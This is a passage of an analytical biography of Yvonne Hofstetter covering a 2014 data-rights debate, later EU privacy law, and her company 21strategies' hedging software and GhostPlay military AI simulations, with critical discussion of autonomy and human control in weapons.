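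Hofstetter's claim that traders like these programs is plausible, but she sold them and would have heard less from traders who gave them up. She also admitted that the machine often makes the better decision under uncertainty, and in those cases it is sensible to rely on it. The danger is that traders lose the ability to notice when it is wrong, but she gave no example of this. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger thought that young people simply used what was available without considering the risks, rather than weighing freedom against guidance.

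### Payment, control and the freedom to stay offline

Hofstetter asked for three new rights, beginning with payment for data. She argued that people contributed their labour to the economy in the industrial revolution, at first under degrading conditions, and that they now also contribute their data, which makes Google and Facebook rich. She suggested "micropayments", an idea she credited to the American technologist Jaron Lanier.

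The payments would be tiny. Facebook took in about 12.5 billion dollars in 2014 and had about 1.4 billion users at the end of the year, so even its entire revenue would have come to only about nine dollars per user. Payment is also hard to reconcile with her appeal to human dignity, because if it is wrong to treat people as raw material, it is still wrong when they are paid.

She also wanted people to have control over their data, because they could not know where it ended up. Another reason she gave was that people need a private sphere to try things out in, and that without one a society does not develop the variety of views a democracy needs.

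The last right was the freedom to stay offline without a penalty, which she called "digital abstinence" in her Tutzing column. She gave the example of a colleague from the military sector who had moved to the United States. She said an insurer had charged him extra because he had no Facebook profile. This case is apparently the origin of the 15% surcharge on health insurance mentioned in the column.

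Hofstetter then urged citizens to recognise what was happening, politicians to make digital infrastructure safe for fundamental rights, and engineers to build phones that do not reveal their owners' location. In the discussion she proposed using multi-agent systems, one of her own company's specialities, as a protective layer around each person that would check which data leave and where they go. She acknowledged the obstacles, saying that German politicians were debating 100 million for IT security over five years while Google spent 8 billion a year on research and development, 400 times as much per year.

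### Blume, Petri and the answer machine

Münch said that one could accuse Hofstetter of a persecution complex. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger rejected this, but pointed out that some of the lecture was about the future. Carsten Trinitis, who taught high-performance computing at the Technical University of Munich, considered the scenarios realistic.

Markus Blume, media-policy spokesman of the CSU, the governing conservative party, called parts of the talk "almost a little dangerous". He feared that such a horror story would make Germans prefer to leave the technology alone, and he gave two examples of the harm he saw in such caution. StudiVZ, a German social network for students, had met every data-protection requirement and gone bankrupt. Other European countries had introduced smart electricity meters, but German rules had made them so complicated and expensive that they were still not available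 in Germany. As an example of the benefits of data, he said the Bavarian blood donation service had compared tens of thousands of series of donors' blood values, with their consent, and could now detect type 2 diabetes much earlier.

Blume was wrong about the bankruptcy, because StudiVZ's operator did not file for insolvency until 2017. But most users had left for Facebook by 2014, which is enough to support his point that privacy alone does not keep customers.

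Hofstetter replied that the two of them basically agreed. She said she wanted better technology, not less of it. A German company had asked how it could control heating without monitoring who was in which room, and she proposed processing the data inside the sensor. The device would measure movement and humidity, work out how much heat the room needed and send out only a control signal. She conceded that this would cost more than standard parts.

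It is a good solution for heating and electricity meters, although even a control signal can reveal that nobody has been home for a week. It does not help the blood donors, because the service can find early signs of diabetes only by comparing many people over several years. Their privacy has to depend on consent. The StudiVZ problem also remains. Hofstetter said that standard technology wins because it is cheap, so the better sensor needs either customers who will pay more for privacy or a law that binds every manufacturer.

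She ended her reply by advising Europeans to skip a stage and build an "answer machine" instead of another search engine, just as Germany had gone straight to coal and steel in the nineteenth century instead of copying English looms. Thomas Petri, Bavaria's data-protection commissioner, took this as a flippant remark but still objected that a machine that supplies the answers is basically what she was warning against. He said that people sometimes contradict themselves and also decide by moral standards, and that self-determination includes the freedom to do so. He also thought a European Google was an illusion, since the European Commission had estimated that catching up with the United States might cost 500 billion to a trillion euros. He preferred common European rules, with penalties like those in competition law.

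The printed discussion contains no reply from Hofstetter, and her own premises would have made it difficult to give one. A search engine returns a list of results for the user to compare, while an answer machine makes the selection, much as the trading programs did for the traders who worried her. She could have argued that a European machine would respect fundamental rights, but people would depend on it just as much.

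### The demands in later EU law

Both guests urged European governments to adopt the General Data Protection Regulation, then still a draft. Since 2018 it has required companies, even those based outside Europe, to build data protection into their products and default settings. It allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, close to what Petri wanted, and its rights to see and delete personal data give people some of the control that Hofstetter demanded. Limits on scoring took longer. The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A study published by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2024), found that credit checks by algorithm were still very opaque and that the law left lenders wide discretion over which factors they use. A new consumer credit directive, which member states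 must apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using social networks as a source for such checks. EU law still gives people no right to payment for their data and no general right to stay offline without a disadvantage.

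## 21strategies, defence AI and a professorship, since 2020

While the EU was writing some of her demands into law, Hofstetter went back to building decision software. In early March 2020 she founded 21strategies, near Munich, with Christian Brandlhuber, her partner at Teramark, and Scott Jon Muller. They soon raised a seven-figure sum from their first outside investors, according to *P+P advises fintech startup 21strategies on seed financing round*, an announcement by the company's law firm, P+P Pöllath + Partners. The money came from Commerzbank, through its early-stage investor Main Incubator, and from Forest Capital, a venture capital firm in the United Arab Emirates. The founders kept a majority of the shares.

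Teramark still existed at this point. Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences, where Hofstetter holds a professorship, published a CV from about 2020 that describes Teramark as a holding company for intellectual property, with her as managing director. This conflicts with the biographies that date her departure to 2018 or 2019 and suggests the liquidation came later. It is unclear whether 21strategies took over any of Teramark's software.

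### HEDGE21 and the treasurer

Like Teramark's RisqLabs, the first product, HEDGE21, dealt with how much of an expected foreign payment a company should hedge, and when. HEDGE21 also covered commodity prices. The program computes a strategy from interest rates, inflation, growth, geopolitical developments and the company's own hedging policy. It then monitors the market and proposes an adjustment when prices become more volatile.

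A simplified calculation shows what such a program has to weigh up. Take again a company that expects 10 million dollars and can sell them forward for 9.09 million euros. If it waits, assume that it will get either 10 million or 8.33 million euros, and let $p$ be the probability of the worse result. Waiting is then worth, on average and in millions of euros,

$$10 - 1.67\,p.$$

This falls below 9.09 when $p$ exceeds about 55%. A program that used only the average would sell nothing forward at 50% and everything at 60%, so a small change in the forecast would reverse the whole position. A hedging policy can prevent this, for instance by requiring the company to hedge between 40% and 80% of the payment. The program then calculates the percentage within the range that people have set.

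The law firm's announcement is ambiguous about who makes the final decision. HEDGE21 provided results to treasurers and finance directors "for making hedging decisions", but its core idea was that a "cognitive machine" would in future decide instead of people. In 2020, then, the machine made recommendations to treasurers, who still decided, with automation as the goal. This is the control strategy that Hofstetter had warned about in 2014, although here it governed a currency position and not a person. The announcement calls HEDGE21 a "command and control system", a military term. It includes no results showing whether the program did better than hedging a fixed percentage.

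### Learning to fight in a simulation

The company's move into defence became public in November 2021, when Hensoldt (2021), a German maker of radars and other military sensors, announced a research project called GhostPlay. The project aimed to develop AI for tactical decisions at very high speed and to study the opportunities, risks and ethical questions. 21strategies supplied the decision algorithms. The other partners were Helmut Schmidt University, which belongs to the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr), Borchert Consulting & Research for strategy and scenarios, and the Fraunhofer institute FKIE for sensor data fusion.

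GhostPlay's funder was dtec.bw, a research centre run by the two Bundeswehr universities. *Master and Servant*, by Borchert, Schuetz and Verbovszky, acknowledges that dtec.bw's money came from NextGenerationEU, the European Union's pandemic recovery programme. The 500 million euros that Defense News mentioned in an article on GhostPlay was the whole four-year package for defence research, of which GhostPlay received only a part.

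In a conventional military simulation, someone has to script the enemy's main moves. This takes so much work that planners test few scenarios, and the enemy never does anything the scriptwriters had not thought of. In GhostPlay, software agents control the attackers and the defenders, and both sides learn. They operate in a "digital twin", a detailed virtual copy of a real landscape with its buildings, vegetation and weather, to which the programmers add models of sensors and weapons.

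The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. An attacking agent might gain points for reaching its target and lose points for each aircraft shot down. Over many runs, it repeats what earned points and drops what did not. Once the attackers find a tactic that works, the defenders have to find a counter, which forces the attackers to improve again. The opponents can also have different strengths, so that a tactic has to succeed against more than one kind of enemy. Hofstetter's pet comparison of 2013 described the same principle.

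This method finds tactics that no officer would have written down. But the agents learn to win in the simulation, and if a simulated radar is worse than the real one, they will learn to exploit a weakness that the real one does not have. Training also optimises the agents only for what the reward includes, so if the designers leave out civilians, nothing in the training discourages the agents from harming them.

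In a 2023 interview with Defense News, Hofstetter said that the programmers could copy a country such as Lithuania "down to the last leaf" from satellite photos and official databases. They could model many enemy weapons from public sources, and old East German military handbooks helped explain Russian tactics in Ukraine. "There is enough info ... kind of scary, really," she said. She had warned for ten years about how much anyone could learn from scattered data, and her project now benefited from such data.

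She also said that GhostPlay stood out for its "third-wave" AI, which made more "human-like" decisions and could surprise an opponent, while second-wave AI only helped people decide better or faster. The term comes from DARPA, the American military research agency, which used it for systems that understand the context they work in. GhostPlay's published methods, deep reinforcement learning with many agents, are common elsewhere, and DARPA would probably have put much of this work in the second wave. "Third wave" is therefore partly a marketing name, a description Hofstetter had once applied to "big data".

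An early application was the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank that Germany had retired and has since given to Ukraine. *Free jazz on the battlefield* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI could improve its defence. In the simulation, the tank learned to use different tactics against helicopters, large drones and swarms, and to deal with the most urgent threat first. The paper calls these results preliminary.

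### Wild Hornets

*Erfolg braucht Taktik* ("Success Needs Tactics", 2024), by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal, describes Wild Hornets, an experiment with the German army's development office. The office wanted to know how small unmanned aircraft, launched to support helicopters, could overcome ground-based air defences.

The army set out a series of increasingly difficult missions. The team placed them in a hilly part of Bavaria between Roth and Neumarkt, which it recreated from the state survey office's free terrain data. It also modelled German, American, Israeli and Russian equipment. In the basic mission, air defences protected a valuable target, and the unmanned aircraft had to disable the defences before they could attack the target. The army specified only the goal, and the agents had to discover the tactic themselves.

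After more than 1.2 million runs, the clearest result was that coordination mattered more than the number of aircraft. A swarm of 12 to 16 aircraft that could divide up the work among themselves was more likely to succeed than 100 aircraft that could not. Aircraft in the smaller swarm could change roles as the situation changed, like the agents in Teramark's delivery scheme.

The team also developed a method for finding air defences. Reconnaissance drones normally fly over an area in regular parallel lines, which makes them easy to predict. The new method starts from an estimate of where the target may be and updates it after every look. If the target is at a site with probability $p$, and the sensor detects a target that is there with probability $d$, then after a look that finds nothing the probability falls to

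$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If four sites are equally likely and the sensor succeeds 80% of the time, finding nothing at one site lowers its probability from 25% to about 6% and raises that of each other site to about 31%. The drone therefore flies on, but it may come back later because the sensor could have missed something. Rescue services have long used the same principle to search for missing ships. In May 2024 the team demonstrated parts of the combined tactics with real drones at the Erding air base.

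The finding about coordination is plausible but hard to check, because the paper summarises the results without giving success rates or margins of error. It also compares a small coordinated swarm with a large uncoordinated one, so readers would need the result for 100 coordinated aircraft as well to judge how much swarm size matters. Some of the tactics require a way of flying that, according to the paper, such aircraft did not yet offer. The demonstration in Erding proved that the software can steer real drones, but not that it can get them past real air defences.

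The authors were also assessing their own work, since Brandlhuber is the chief technology officer of 21strategies and Heiko Borchert's consulting firm was another partner. They argued that GhostPlay avoids the bias of human analysts because it calculates results from a huge number of scenarios. This is only partly true, since people still choose the terrain, the sensor models and the reward, and running more scenarios does not correct a wrong assumption built into all of them.

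### From currency risk to unmanned boats

In January 2023 Hensoldt took a minority stake in 21strategies, its partner in GhostPlay, as part of a new financing round. Hensoldt (2023) called it its first investment of this kind and gave no price. It wanted 21strategies' methods mainly for managing sensors and for electronic warfare, in which each side tries to detect, disrupt or deceive the other's radars and radio links.

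GhostPlay's naval successor, GhostPlay@SEA, followed in 2025, again with money from dtec.bw. Atlas Elektronik, the marine electronics division of the shipbuilder thyssenkrupp Marine Systems, leads it. The project simulates threats such as drone swarms and autonomous submarines and tests whether tactics learned in the simulation work on real equipment, according to Mönch's *thyssenkrupp Marine Systems’ marine electronics division ATLAS ELEKTRONIK leads innovative GhostPlay@SEA project*. Rozouvan reported in *Atlas Elektronik takes lead on GhostPlay@SEA naval simulation project* that 21strategies again writes the decision software. Hensoldt, Borchert's firm and Helmut Schmidt University stayed on, and the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall and a NATO centre for operations in shallow waters joined.

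By then 21strategies was mainly a defence company. In a 2025 presentation, *AI beyond human limits*, the company reported 30 staff and described itself as profitable and as a direct supplier to armed forces. It listed hedge21, which Commerzbank had backed, as "deferred" and a candidate for a spin-off. Its remaining commercial product, flow21, uses a multi-agent system to coordinate orders and machines in factories, which continues Hofstetter's work on supply chains.

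The military products include tactics21, the simulated battlefield, and JATOC (Joint Autonomous Tactical Operations Core), software that runs on board unmanned land, sea or air vehicles and lets them cooperate, even without satellite navigation. The company gives the example of monitoring the Russian "shadow fleet" in the Baltic, old tankers with obscure owners that carry oil despite sanctions. A group of unmanned boats would watch the sea lanes, redistribute tasks among themselves and call a larger ship if they needed help. 21strategies planned a first maritime demonstration for 2026.

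On 5 November 2026 the company and its partners presented GhostPlay@SEA at a demonstration day in Berlin, according to hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026).

### Honorary professor and NATO representative

Hofstetter's professorship is a part-time post, not a salaried chair. Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University lists her as "Adjunct Professor for Digitization and Society" at its Centre for Ethics and Responsibility in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. Her biography for Rise of AI calls the post an honorary professorship and dates it to 2020. Both titles probably translate *Honorarprofessorin*, a title German universities give to experienced practitioners who teach alongside their main job.

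The year of her appointment, 2020, comes from her own biography, as the university gives no date. The university's CV for her fits that year well, since it names her as head of 21strategies and lists a book chapter from 2020 as still in press. GESDA still gave the university as her affiliation in 2024. According to the CV, her advisory work included seats on Deutsche Telekom's data protection advisory board and the scientific board of the Institute for Digital Ethics at Stuttgart Media University.

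Since 2023, according to the Rise of AI biography, Hofstetter has represented Germany on NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which is meant to help member states use military AI responsibly. She is therefore helping to develop standards for the kind of systems she sells. Governments often appoint people from industry to such bodies because they need members who understand the technology. But in 2014 Hofstetter complained that stock exchanges lobbied for the high-frequency trading they profited from, and she could be suspected of similar self-interest.

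### Explaining the step into defence

Nobody appears to have criticised Hofstetter in print for becoming a defence supplier, and she does not seem to have justified the decision in writing. Her most direct explanation is a short statement on Hensoldt's investment, in which she presented the move as a return. She said her team had worked for military research laboratories, had then used its methods for hedging, and was "once again making our AI tech stack available for defence as well". This agrees with older biographies that mention the arms industry, but she named no laboratory or project. She also called currency and commodity hedging "more than ever a national security and preparedness issue", which made the two halves of her business sound more closely related than they are.

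She already had links to military research and an interest in the ethics of weapons before she founded 21strategies. In 2019 she reviewed the strategy of FKIE, the institute that later joined GhostPlay. That year she also published an article on AI in war, *Das fünfte Gebot im KI-Krieg*, with Wolfgang Koch, a data fusion expert at FKIE, and the lawyer Friedrich Graf von Westphalen. The title refers to the commandment not to kill. She also helped to start a working group on responsible technology for FCAS, a European programme for a new combat aircraft and the drones that would accompany it.

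Her concern about European security is older too. In *Der unsichtbare Krieg* (2019) she argued that hostile states were attacking democracies digitally, and in 2020 she published an essay in English on Europe's strategic role. In the 2025 presentation, 21strategies cites war in Europe and a "war on democracies" as reasons to buy its products. In 2013 she saw the danger to freedom mainly in companies that analyse citizens. If hostile states are the greater danger, building weapons software can look like another way to defend that freedom.

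The move also fits Teramark's rule against applying data fusion to people, since GhostPlay analyses aircraft, radars and terrain. But helicopters and air-defence vehicles have people inside them, and a rule that protected people from having a bank profile their spending does not address when a machine may attack them.

On that question, Hofstetter pointed to "value-based engineering" and promised systems that meet clients' legal and ethical requirements. In this method, developers ask early on whom a system will affect and which values are at stake, and turn the answers into technical requirements. To protect human control, they might require that an operator can call off an attack until the last few seconds. The method is sensible, but its effect depends entirely on the requirements it produces. Hofstetter gave no examples of these in her statement, and the Wild Hornets paper deals only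 with military effectiveness. It describes a swarm that can find and attack targets autonomously, and does not mention a person who must approve the attack. A study of tactics in a simulation can leave this out, but a real weapon would need a rule on human approval.

The difficulty is greatest with JATOC. 21strategies advertises it for "contested" environments, where an enemy may jam radio links and satellite navigation. If a boat loses contact with its operator, it can hold fire and perhaps fail in its mission, or it can decide alone. In the 2025 presentation, 21strategies promises autonomy and "AI-driven decision-making" but does not say which the boat would do. It also promises to "turn UxVs [unmanned vehicles of any kind] and soldiers into a coordinated force". In her first newspaper essay, Hofstetter had objected that a lorry driver who takes directions from a software agent becomes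 part of the machine.
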